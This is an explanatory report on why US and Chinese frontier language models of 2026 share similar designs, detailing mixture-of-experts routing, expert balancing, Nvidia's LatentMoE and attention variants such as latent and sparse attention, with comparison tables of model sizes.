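# Why American and Chinese frontier AI models have come to be built alike, and what this means for risk-taking

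## Which labs, models and design choices are being compared?

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. The two groups answer to different governments and have access to different chips, but by late 2026 they build their models from much the same components. This has several possible explanations, each of which would leave different evidence. The similarity also matters for safety, because companies with the same technology may face the same dangers but handle them differently.

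Two releases from late 2026 show how similar American and Chinese designs can be. On 20 November the Chinese internet company Tencent put the weights of its flagship model, Hy4, online for anyone to download, and on 1 December Amazon did the same with a model called Ergo. Both are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Each layer of Ergo has 256 experts to choose from, and a token goes through eight of them plus one shared expert that handles every token, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of published model designs, lists the same arrangement for Hy4. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for any one token. Hy4 has 770 billion and uses 49 billion, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases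 Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Both models can take in about a million tokens at once, but Ergo handles only text, while Hy4 also handles images and video.

The pattern is older than either model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used it in DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. That model has 256 experts, eight of which are chosen per token, plus one shared expert, and 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active. Amazon and Tencent may both have followed DeepSeek, or their own experiments may have led them to the same design, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

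### Inside a model, and how it gets there

A language model cuts text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (61 in DeepSeek V3), and the model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs again.

Nearly all current models are transformers. A standard transformer layer first applies attention, which moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token up to that point, and gives that token a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in the key and the weights sum to one. The current token receives the weighted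 sum of the values, Σ wᵢvᵢ. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, the model stores them in a KV cache and rereads them for every new token. This cache takes a lot of memory when the text is long.

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in the matrices that carry out these steps. In an example from Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, which uses vectors of 1,024 numbers, one layer's plain feed-forward network consists of two 1,024-by-4,096 matrices and has about 8.4 million parameters. An MoE model replaces this network with many experts, so the total parameter count grows with the number of experts, while the active count grows only with the number used for each token. Raschka notes that in most MoE models the experts hold more than 90% of all parameters.

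All of this is architecture, meaning the layers, their sizes and how information passes between them. The parameters start out random, and training sets them in stages. In pretraining, the model reads trillions of tokens and adjusts its parameters to predict the next one better. In fine-tuning, it imitates examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training shifts the parameters towards whatever earned a reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a full sequence: 20 trillion tokens of pretraining, an extension to million-token texts, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a form of distillation. Distillation generally means training one model on the outputs of another; in this form, several teacher models score the student's own answers. The training recipe consists of the data, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), the order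 of stages and the reward methods.

Labs can change how they train a model without changing its architecture. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, kept the text architecture of its Kimi K2.5 model for K2.6 and mainly changed the training. Raschka suspects that most recent gains come from data and algorithms rather than major architectural changes. If that is right, two models with identical architectures can still differ widely in capability, and comparing architectures leaves out the data and training methods, which are harder to compare.

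### The labs

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) tracks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the American side and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai on the Chinese side. That is a sensible core, but it is too narrow for comparing designs because the three American companies do not disclose the designs of their best models. The table therefore adds Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA on the American side and Tencent and MiniMax on the Chinese side. Ergo's sizes come from Mint and the rest from Raschka's gallery.

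| Lab | Country | A recent model | Total / active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-6 Astra | unpublished | closed |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | unpublished | closed |
| Google | US | Gemini series | unpublished | closed |
| Meta | US | Muse model (October 2026) | 816B / 42B | open |
| Amazon | US | Ergo | 1.1T / 55B | open |
| NVIDIA | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B / 55B | open |
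| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | open |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 (April 2026) | 1.6T / 49B | open |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.4 | about 750B / not listed | open up to GLM 5.3; no licence yet for 5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.5 (February 2026) | 397B / 17B | open |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 770B / 49B | open |
| MiniMax | China | successor to M3 (October 2026) | 428B / 23B | open |

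The list could also include Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, which has a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, which released one with 975 billion in July 2026.

### What outsiders can see

Chinese labs usually release their flagship models with weights and a technical report. When Tencent (2026) launched Hy4 on 4 November, it said that weights and system cards would follow within days. It released the weights sixteen days later with a safety evaluation card. Moonshot wrote a report on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and theory papers such as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) soon cited it. Anyone who downloads such a model can read the number of layers, their widths and the number of experts from its files.

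Outsiders can generally check an open model's architecture for themselves, but they have to rely on the developer's account of its training data and methods. Raschka separates open-weight models, which come with weights and the code to run them, from open-source models in the strict sense, which also come with training code and datasets. Most of the open models in the table are open-weight only. Some releases go further. AMD, for example, offers a saved copy of its small Instella-MoE model from every stage of training (*Introducing Instella-MoE*).

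OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their GPT, Claude and Gemini flagships, and the sizes in circulation are outside estimates. scaling01 repeats a figure of around 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a rumour of 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos. The lack of figures also hampers research. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which compares four models, had a published size only for DeepSeek V3 and ranked the Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI models by size using guesses based on price and speed. Outsiders can reasonably infer, but not check, that the closed American flagships are also MoE transformers.

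Architectures can therefore be compared only for American models with open weights, including a few from the otherwise closed labs. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Raschka compared the 20-billion-parameter version with a Qwen3 model of similar size from Alibaba and found nearly the same components in different proportions. The Qwen model has 48 layers and 128 small experts, while gpt-oss has 24 layers and 32 large experts.

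This evidence comes from open American models, which don't perform like the closed ones. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo against both kinds on private tasks drawn from its own businesses. On the longest tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and GPT-6 Astra 44.9, against 20.5 for Ergo and 13.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap could be due to size, the training recipe or an unpublished change to the architecture, and nobody outside the labs can say which. The similarity of Ergo and Hy4 is therefore good evidence about what engineers in both countries now regard as a sound design, but weaker evidence about the best American systems.

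Some American releases are Chinese models with further training. Fireworks adapted Kimi K3 to reason more briefly, and Nous Research fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. These models are relevant to the discussion of open weights, but their similarity to the Chinese originals doesn't show two labs arriving at the same design.

### Convergence and common ancestry

Much of the similarity between American and Chinese models was there from the start. Google's 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, and labs in both countries built on it. Meta released Llama in 2023, and many Chinese models of that year followed its layout, including 01.AI's Yi and Alibaba's early Qwen models. Llama also spread smaller components. Rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, dates from 2021, but according to Raschka it became standard only after Llama used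 it.

Convergence means similarity that grows over time. Showing it requires designs from at least two dates and at least one lab that changed direction. Meta is a fairly clear case. Its largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, had no experts. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) found Llama 4, from 2025, very similar overall to DeepSeek V3, though it sent each token through two large experts where DeepSeek V3 used nine small ones. Meta's model of October 2026 picks eight experts from 256. On this component, Meta moved in two steps from a different design to nearly the same one as DeepSeek V3, and common ancestry can't explain that. Other components, especially attention, have changed in more varied ways, so the models have to be compared component by component.

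Models' outputs can also converge, independently of their design. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models, ordered by release date, by their answers to a large shared set of prompts. It cautions that answers may grow alike while the internal workings stay distinct. It seems just as possible for models with similar internal workings to answer differently, given how much the training recipe matters.

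*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* chose its four models from separate companies in two countries, partly on the assumption that such models were less likely to share data and design choices. That assumption is in doubt for models of 2026.

### Four explanations and the traces they should leave

Published research is the most obvious channel: one lab describes a method, and others read the paper and use it. If a component spread this way, adoption should follow the paper by roughly the time it takes to train a new model, and the adopters should cite it. Tencent's use of DeepSeek's sparse attention fits this pattern well. A smaller Tencent model from April 2026 did not use the method, but the August preview of Hy4 did, under DeepSeek's name for it. Open weights can spread a design in the same way, because the files show a model's layout even when no paper describes it.

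Researchers who change labs also bring knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which data to throw out or which promising ideas failed at scale. If these moves help make models alike, labs should share habits that appear in no paper, and those habits should turn up at a lab after it hires from another. Raschka names staff rotation between leading labs as one reason their models look alike, but calls the idea pure speculation. Outsiders would struggle to find firmer evidence because this knowledge is unpublished.

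Copying, mostly through distillation, should show up in what a model writes. A student model picks up its teacher's phrasing and mistakes, and sometimes gives the teacher's name when a user asks who made it. Anthropic has several times reported tracing distillation campaigns against its models to Chinese labs, and scaling01 thinks some of the recent Chinese gains came this way, but concedes that nobody knows how much. But a student can have any number of layers and experts, whatever its teacher has, so even large-scale copying of Claude's answers would not explain why Hy4 and Ergo have the same expert count.

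The remaining possibility is that the problem has few good solutions. Labs everywhere face limits on memory, chips and money, and similar limits may push them to similar designs whether or not they talk to each other. Raschka's other suggestion fits this explanation: no one has yet found anything better than the transformer. If common constraints are the cause, labs should reach similar designs independently and at about the same time, including labs outside the US and China. The evidence seems at first to support this, since Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany, Upstage in South Korea and Sarvam in India all released sparse MoE models in 2026.

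Labs in third countries could also read DeepSeek's papers, and Mistral's largest model uses a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. A match between their models and American or Chinese ones is evidence of common constraints only if the lab developed the idea before it was published or solved the same problem by a different method.

The explanations can also combine, and they probably did for Ergo and Hy4. Amazon and Tencent had two years to read DeepSeek's design, so it seems unlikely that they arrived at eight experts from 256 wholly on their own. Coincidence is still possible, because both numbers are powers of two, which suit the hardware. Publication would explain how the two companies learned of the pattern, and cost would explain why both wanted a model that uses only 5 or 6% of its parameters on each token.

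## Why did both sides adopt mixture-of-experts?

More parameters generally let a model store more knowledge, but each parameter in use requires arithmetic, which labs pay for both in training and whenever a user sends a prompt. MoE reduces this cost by leaving most parameters unused on any one token, so labs in both countries had a reason to adopt it. They also built on each other's work. Google developed the sparse version of MoE, DeepSeek reworked it, and American companies have since built on DeepSeek's version.

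### How the layer works

An MoE layer has N experts and a small extra component called the router, which selects the ones to run. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the standard form of the calculation. The router stores a vector eᵢ for each expert i. When a token arrives with vector x, the router computes a score sᵢ for every expert, typically the dot product x·eᵢ, and keeps the k experts with the highest scores. It turns the scores of this top set T into weights that sum to one, and the layer adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts to the token's vector:

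gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ∈T exp(sⱼ)

y = x + Σᵢ∈T gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. If k is 2 and the two highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and none of the other experts run. Many recent models replace the exponential with a sigmoid, which maps each score separately to a number between 0 and 1. The router then rescales the chosen experts' values to sum to 1. If a model has shared experts, they bypass the router, and the layer adds their outputs to y.

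Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, though news reports tend to describe them as subject specialists. NDTV's *Meta Launches Llama 4* (2025), for example, mentions physics and poetry. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that an expert is a small stack of matrices. Each layer has its own pool of experts, so the first expert in one layer is unrelated to the first expert in the next. Any division of labour among them emerges in training and need not match categories that people would recognise.

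### What sparsity saves

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them, or about 3.7%, on each token. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion and uses 42 billion, or about 5.1%. Each parameter in use requires roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. K3 therefore needs about 208 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters on every token, would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. Muse Spark Open needs about 84 billion, and a dense model of its size would need 1.6 trillion, or 19 times as many. These estimates leave out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

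MoE also reduces the computation needed for training in the same way. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot trained K3's predecessor on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion of its trillion parameters active. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, against 9 × 10²⁵ for a dense model with a trillion parameters. This comparison somewhat overstates MoE's advantage, because a dense model with the same total would probably be better. A lab's real alternative is a smaller dense model, and MoE saves less computation compared with that.

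Nearly all of K3's parameters are in its experts. Each routed expert has three 3,584-by-3,072 matrices (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026), or about 33 million parameters. With 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers, that comes to 2.7 trillion parameters. Each token uses 16 of these experts per layer, which account for about 49 billion of the model's 104 billion active parameters. The rest are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that run on every token. K3 therefore uses 3.7% of its parameters for each token, although its router selects fewer than 2% of the routed experts.

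Mixture-of-experts does not reduce the memory a model needs, because the next token may go to any expert and all of them have to be loaded. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, the format that SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists for it. Meta advertises that two Apple desktop computers can run Muse Spark Open, but Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) specifies that each must have 512 gigabytes of memory. The weights fit on those two machines only at about ten bits per parameter or fewer, since at 16 bits they would take up 1.6 terabytes.

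A mixture-of-experts model also reads fewer weights from memory per token than a dense model of the same total size when it serves one user at a time. Much of this benefit disappears on a busy server, because tokens from many users are processed together and go to different experts. If K3's router spread tokens evenly and independently, a batch of 64 tokens would need about 68% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 256 would need about 99%.

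### Keeping every expert in use

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, which raises their scores further, while the others hardly learn. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because labs spread the experts across many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one to finish.

The older remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty that training adds when loads are uneven. A strong penalty can make the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek's alternative gives each expert a bias bᵢ. The router picks the experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ but weights their outputs using only the score sᵢ. After each training step, an overloaded expert's bias falls by a small fixed amount, and an underloaded expert's bias rises by the same amount. Suppose expert A has a score of 0.70 and a bias of −0.04 because it has been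 overloaded, while expert B has a score of 0.65 and a bias of +0.03. If the router has one place left to fill, it picks B, whose total is 0.68 to A's 0.66, but weights B's output using 0.65.

The common name for this method, "auxiliary-loss-free", is slightly misleading. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, points out that DeepSeek V3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 both combine the bias with a balancing loss, and Upstage's own experiment also favoured adding one. Other labs have changed how they update the bias. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the American start-up Arcee, describes an update rule with momentum and a soft limit. For K3, Moonshot avoided changing the bias by a fixed step, which with nearly 900 experts either overshoots or takes too long. Its Quantile Balancing uses one batch of scores to calculate the bias that would have given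 each expert its fair share of tokens, then applies that bias at the next training step. Labs in at least three countries have worked on this mechanism, all starting from DeepSeek's version or something very close to it.

### From Google to DeepSeek and back

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) dates from 1991, but originally every expert processed every input, so adding experts added computation. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google ran only the top few experts for each input, which let a model grow without its computation per token growing in proportion. Google's GShard added MoE layers to the transformer, with two experts per token, and the company trained a multilingual model of more than 600 billion parameters on 2,048 of its own chips. Its Switch Transformer used one expert per token, which simplified the system and reduced traffic between chips.

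Researchers also tried other ways to assign tokens in those years. Li describes one in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so that loads balance exactly. But this method works on a whole batch at once, which suits chatbots badly because they produce one token at a time. Most labs stayed with the top-k router.

In December 2023, the French company Mistral released Mixtral, an MoE model that uses two of its eight large experts for each token. Its routing was conventional, but anyone could download the weights, and Mixtral showed that fine-tuning and running an MoE model could be practical outside a company like Google.

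DeepSeekMoE followed in January 2024 with two changes. It split each large expert into several small ones and used more of them per token, for the same amount of arithmetic. A router that picks two experts from 16 has 120 possible combinations, while one that picks eight from 64 quarter-sized experts has 4.4 billion. DeepSeek also added shared experts, so that the routed ones would not each have to learn the same common knowledge used for nearly every token. DeepSeek-V2 applied this design to a model with 236 billion parameters and limited the number of chips to which each token could be sent. DeepSeek-V3 added the bias-based balancing in December 2024.

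More labs have adopted small experts than shared ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B activates eight of its 128 small experts, and neither it nor Muse Spark Open has a shared expert. Labs seem to have tested DeepSeek's ideas and kept what worked for them, rather than copying the whole design.

Moonshot openly used DeepSeek's architecture as the starting point for Kimi K2, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, and raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 after finding gains from greater sparsity. The origins of Llama 4, Meta's first MoE release, are harder to trace. TechTarget's *With Llama 4, Meta ups stakes in open model race* presents it partly as a response to DeepSeek. But Llama 4 came out in April 2025, only four months after DeepSeek V3, which is little time to design and train a model of that size. Its larger version, Maverick, sends each token to one routed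 expert and one shared expert. The single routed expert is closer to Google's Switch Transformer, while the shared expert resembles DeepSeekMoE, which Meta could have read more than a year earlier.

The table lists four models from each country. The Llama 4 figures come from NDTV and TechTarget, the Kimi K2 figures from Li and codepointer, and most of the others from Raschka's gallery.

| Model | Country | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token (routed + shared) |
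|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | China | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B | 5.5% | 256 | 8 + 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | Apr 2025 | 400B | 17B | 4.3% | 128 | 1 + 1 |
| Kimi K2 | China | Jul 2025 | 1.04T | 33B | 3.1% | 384 | 8 + 1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | US | Mar 2026 | 120B | 12B | 10% | 512 | 22 + 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | Apr 2026 | 1.6T | 49B | 3.1% | 384 | 6 + 1 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Jul 2026 | 2.8T | 104B | 3.7% | 896 | 16 + 2 |
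| Muse Spark Open | US | Oct 2026 | 816B | 42B | 5.1% | 256 | 8 + 0 |
| Ergo | US | Dec 2026 | 1.1T | 55B | 5.0% | 256 | 8 + 1 |

The Chinese models in the table are larger and somewhat sparser on average, but by late 2026 models from different companies in the same country differ at least as much as Chinese models differ from American ones. Among the American models, Ergo follows DeepSeek V3's pattern, while Nvidia's Nemotron differs from every other model in the table. Among the Chinese models, MiniMax's October model uses four of 128 routed experts, while K3 uses 16 of 896.

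### What is known about the closed American models

Google said in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a sparse MoE transformer, but it gave neither the size nor the number of experts. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture at its 2023 launch, and the accounts that describe it as an MoE model come from leaks. Both companies have since released small open MoE models. The larger gpt-oss model uses four of 128 experts for each token, and one version of Google's Gemma 4 uses eight of 128 plus a shared one, though other Gemma 4 models are dense. Both companies therefore know how to train MoE models, which strengthens the inference that their current flagships use the design. Anthropic has no open model that could provide similar evidence.

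*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, states that MoE has become central to many of the best proprietary models as well as open ones. Nvidia sells chips to most of these labs and may know more than the public does, but the paper names no proprietary model.

At least one closed American flagship of 2026, Meta's Muse Spark, was probably an MoE model. Meta did not disclose the model's parameter count or architecture when it launched in April, as *Life After Llama* noted. In October, Meta released what CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* calls an open-weight version of the same model, which is a sparse MoE transformer. The two versions seem likely to share a design, though Meta's release doesn't prove it.

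### LatentMoE: from Nvidia to Moonshot and Meta

Muse Spark Open also contains a newer kind of MoE layer, which Nvidia introduced and Moonshot used before Meta's open release. Elango and colleagues designed it after working out what slows an MoE model down in practice. Their example was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B running on 64 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A GB200 can perform 1,250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it is fully used only if each expert has about 1,400 tokens to process at once. When users need fast replies, an expert gets a few hundred, and the chip spends most of its time reading weights. With larger batches, the main delay comes from sending tokens between chips to reach their experts, which they estimate takes about nine times as long as the arithmetic.

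Both costs shrink if the vectors that go to the experts are shorter. A LatentMoE layer therefore multiplies x by a matrix W↓, which compresses it from d numbers to ℓ. The experts work at this smaller width, and a second matrix W↑ expands their weighted sum back to d:

y = x + W↑ Σᵢ∈T gᵢEᵢ(W↓x) + the outputs of any shared experts

The router and the shared experts still read the full vector. If d is four times ℓ, each routed expert has a quarter of the parameters, and the chips exchange a quarter of the data for each expert that a token uses.

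Nvidia tested two ways to use this saving. The "efficient" version has four times as many experts as a standard MoE layer but runs the same number per token, so it costs less to run. The "accurate" version also runs four times as many per token, which brings the cost back to roughly that of a standard layer. The paper's theoretical argument for the accurate version is that the router can choose from far more combinations of experts. In the Qwen example, the number of combinations would rise from about 1.4 trillion to a 51-digit number. This argument is loose because no model could learn to use more than a tiny fraction of them, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

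The first experiments used a model with 16 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, whose architecture and settings came from DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Compression by a factor of up to four did not hurt quality as long as the number of experts grew to match, but quality fell markedly when the researchers compressed by four without adding experts. At full compression, the efficient version ended with the same prediction error as the standard model, and the accurate version ended with a lower one.

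They then trained two larger sets of models. The first were transformers with 95 billion parameters, which they tested after 300 billion tokens of training. The second were hybrids with 73 billion parameters, which they tested after a trillion tokens. The hybrids replace most attention layers with Mamba, a mechanism that needs less computation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, test general knowledge.

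| Model | Version | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | MMLU | Code | Maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Standard MoE | 8.5B | 29.3 | 59.0 | 40.3 | 64.4 | 74.3 |
| Transformer | Accurate | 8.4B | 34.9 | 62.2 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 75.2 |
| Transformer | Efficient | 5.6B | 34.8 | 61.1 | 40.7 | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| Hybrid | Standard MoE | 8.1B | 48.3 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
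| Hybrid | Accurate | 8.0B | 52.9 | 72.1 | 55.1 | 80.2 | 82.1 |
| Hybrid | Efficient | 5.9B | 51.3 | 71.3 | 53.1 | 77.0 | 80.8 |

The accurate version won on every test in both sets, with settings that Nvidia had tuned for the standard model. Some margins, such as half a point in maths for the transformer, are small enough to be noise. The gains on the knowledge tests are larger and appear in both sets. The efficient version did slightly worse than the standard model in maths and common sense, so its efficiency came with some loss of accuracy.

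The accurate version was also supposed to run as fast as the standard one, and it nearly did. On two H100 chips it was 12% slower with a single request and at most about 6% slower with 16 or more. The paper's evidence for very large models is weaker because it comes from a simulation. Using Kimi K2 as its example, Nvidia estimated that a standard design would need another 350 billion parameters to match a LatentMoE version, and would then run between 1.24 and 3.46 times slower. The researchers extrapolated the 350 billion figure from the MMLU scores of much smaller dense Qwen models.

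Nvidia's LatentMoE paper draws openly on Chinese work. It takes test models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, cites DeepSeekMoE for the argument about combinations, and uses DeepSeek's bias-based balancing, with a light balancing loss, in its larger runs. Nvidia had already described LatentMoE in 2025 as part of its plans for Nemotron 3, so other labs knew of the idea before the full paper appeared in January 2026.

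Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), and released the weights about ten days later. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), credits a "Stable LatentMoE" framework with making it workable to route each token to 16 of 896 experts. The name alone ties K3 to Nvidia's work, whether or not Moonshot cites it, and Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls the component essentially the same as the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The changes from K2 to K3 also fit Nvidia's recipe for the accurate version. Moonshot halved the width of the experts' input from 7,168 to 3,584, doubled the routed experts per token from eight to 16, and slightly more than doubled the total number of experts.

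But Moonshot changed the layer. It compresses by a factor of two, where Nvidia compresses by four. To stop values from growing out of control as they pass through the extra matrices, it rescales the experts' combined output before expanding it, and each expert uses an activation function whose output cannot exceed 100 in size. The word "Stable" presumably refers to changes like these. Their effect is hard to isolate. Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, but *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* lists the sparser MoE design as one of several causes, alongside new attention methods and better data.

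In Meta's Muse Spark Open, the experts work on 4,096 numbers, while the rest of the model uses 8,192. Raschka groups it with Nemotron 3, K3 and Marin Mochi, from the open research project Marin, as variants of one layout. Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, from November, also has latent experts. Meta's version scales and normalises each expert's output separately. It also keeps to eight of 256 experts, so Meta does not seem to have used the saving for the larger pool of experts that Nvidia recommends.

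Meta probably did not learn the technique from Moonshot's K3, even though both companies use the same compression ratio. Meta released its model less than three months after K3's weights came out, and training a model of 816 billion parameters usually takes longer than that. If the closed Muse Spark of April already had the same layers, Meta must have chosen them before K3 was public. Nvidia's work is the more plausible source, though Meta could also have reached the idea on its own, since compressing a large matrix through a narrower one is a standard trick that DeepSeek had already used in attention.

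## How similar is the rest of the architecture?

American and Chinese labs agree less about attention than about experts. In Meta's Muse Spark Open, most layers attend only to nearby earlier text. Nvidia has replaced most of the attention in its Nemotron models with another mechanism, and most Chinese flagships compress the stored text, search it selectively or summarise it in a memory of fixed size. All these designs are meant to reduce the computation and memory needed for long texts, which matters more now that AI agents work through hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, documents and their own earlier steps.

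### Why long texts are expensive

Each layer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries. When a model reads n tokens, each head compares every token with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons. A thousand tokens need about half a million comparisons, and a million tokens need about 500 billion, a million times as many.

Memory grows only in proportion to the text, but every conversation needs its own KV cache. For ordinary attention, the size of the cache is:

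bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × 2

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, treats eight KV heads of 128 numbers each as a common configuration. Each head stores a key and a value per token, and each 16-bit number takes two bytes, so each layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes, or 4 KiB, per token. A model with 62 such layers needs 248 KiB per token, and 248 GiB for the 1,048,576 tokens that many recent flagships accept.

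### Shared keys and sliding windows

Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta released in August 2026, uses the two simplest savings. The first is grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each of Glimmer's 52 layers has 32 query heads but only two KV heads, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026). The second is sliding-window attention, in which a layer reads only the most recent tokens (2,048 in Glimmer) and discards older keys and values. Glimmer has three of these local layers for every global layer, which reads the whole text.

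With 128 numbers per head, 32 separate KV heads would need 104 GiB of cache at a length of 131,072 tokens. Sharing KV heads reduces this to 6.5 GiB. The windows reduce it further to about 1.7 GiB, because only the 13 global layers have caches that keep growing. The drawback is that information from the start of a long text can reach a local layer only through a global layer or a long chain of overlapping windows.

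Most of the large American open models work this way. Muse Spark Open has 46 local and 16 global layers, and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has 36 and 12. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has five local layers for each global one, the same ratio as Google's Gemma 4. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* calls Glimmer's design Gemma-like.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), from 2024, stores one compressed vector per token in place of full keys and values. The layer multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix W↓ to get a much shorter vector c, from which each head can recover its own key and value:

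c = W↓h,  k = Wₖc,  v = Wᵥc

The layer doesn't need to rebuild the keys, because q·(Wₖc) equals (Wₖᵀq)·c. It transforms the current query once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. For the values, it adds up the weighted c vectors first and applies Wᵥ once at the end. In Kimi K3, each MLA layer stores 576 numbers (1,152 bytes) per token, a little over a quarter of what GQA with eight KV heads needs.

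### Sparse attention

MLA makes the cache smaller, but each new token still has to be compared with every earlier one. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which appeared in September 2025 with the V3.2-Exp model, adds a small component called an indexer that picks out the tokens worth reading. For the current token t, it gives each earlier token s a score:

I(t,s) = Σₕ wₜₕ · max(0, qₜₕ·kₛ)

The queries q and keys k in this formula belong to the indexer and are smaller than those of the main attention. The weights w depend on the current token. The layer then applies ordinary attention only to the highest-scoring tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro selects at most 2,048 tokens, so in a million-token text each of its 24 sparse layers attends to about 0.2% of the text.

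The indexer still scores every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length, although each one takes much less computation. Sparse attention also saves no memory by itself. The model has to keep tokens that the indexer doesn't select now because they may be useful later, and the indexer needs stored keys of its own. When Moonshot added DSA to K3's MLA layers to make K3.1 Pro, the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token, according to Raschka's figures. The extra 6 KiB exactly matches the space that one 128-number indexer key in each of the 24 layers would take up.

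DeepSeek V4 reduces both the memory and the computation that attention needs by merging tokens. Its compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one cache entry, using a learned weighted average, and an indexer then selects which entries to read. Its heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, which number only 8,192 at the full context length. Both kinds of layer also read a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

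*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes the smaller V4-Flash as having 21 layers of compressed sparse attention, which pick 512 entries each, and 20 layers of heavily compressed attention. For 32 conversations of about 64,000 tokens each, *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) puts the memory use of the 21 sparse layers at 14.1 GB and that of the other 20 at about 0.34 GB. Indexer keys account for a fifth of the 14.1 GB. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the full-size V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 does, even though V4 has more active parameters.

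### Linear layers

In linear attention, each head updates a fixed-size matrix S with every token instead of keeping a growing cache. In the simplest version, a token with key k and value v changes S to S + vkᵀ, and a later query q retrieves Sq. If all the keys had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, a query equal to an old key would return exactly the value stored with it. But a long text has far more tokens than a key has dimensions, so the keys can't all be at right angles, and a query also retrieves parts of other tokens' values. A 128-by-128 matrix holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens in one ordinary attention head of the same width.

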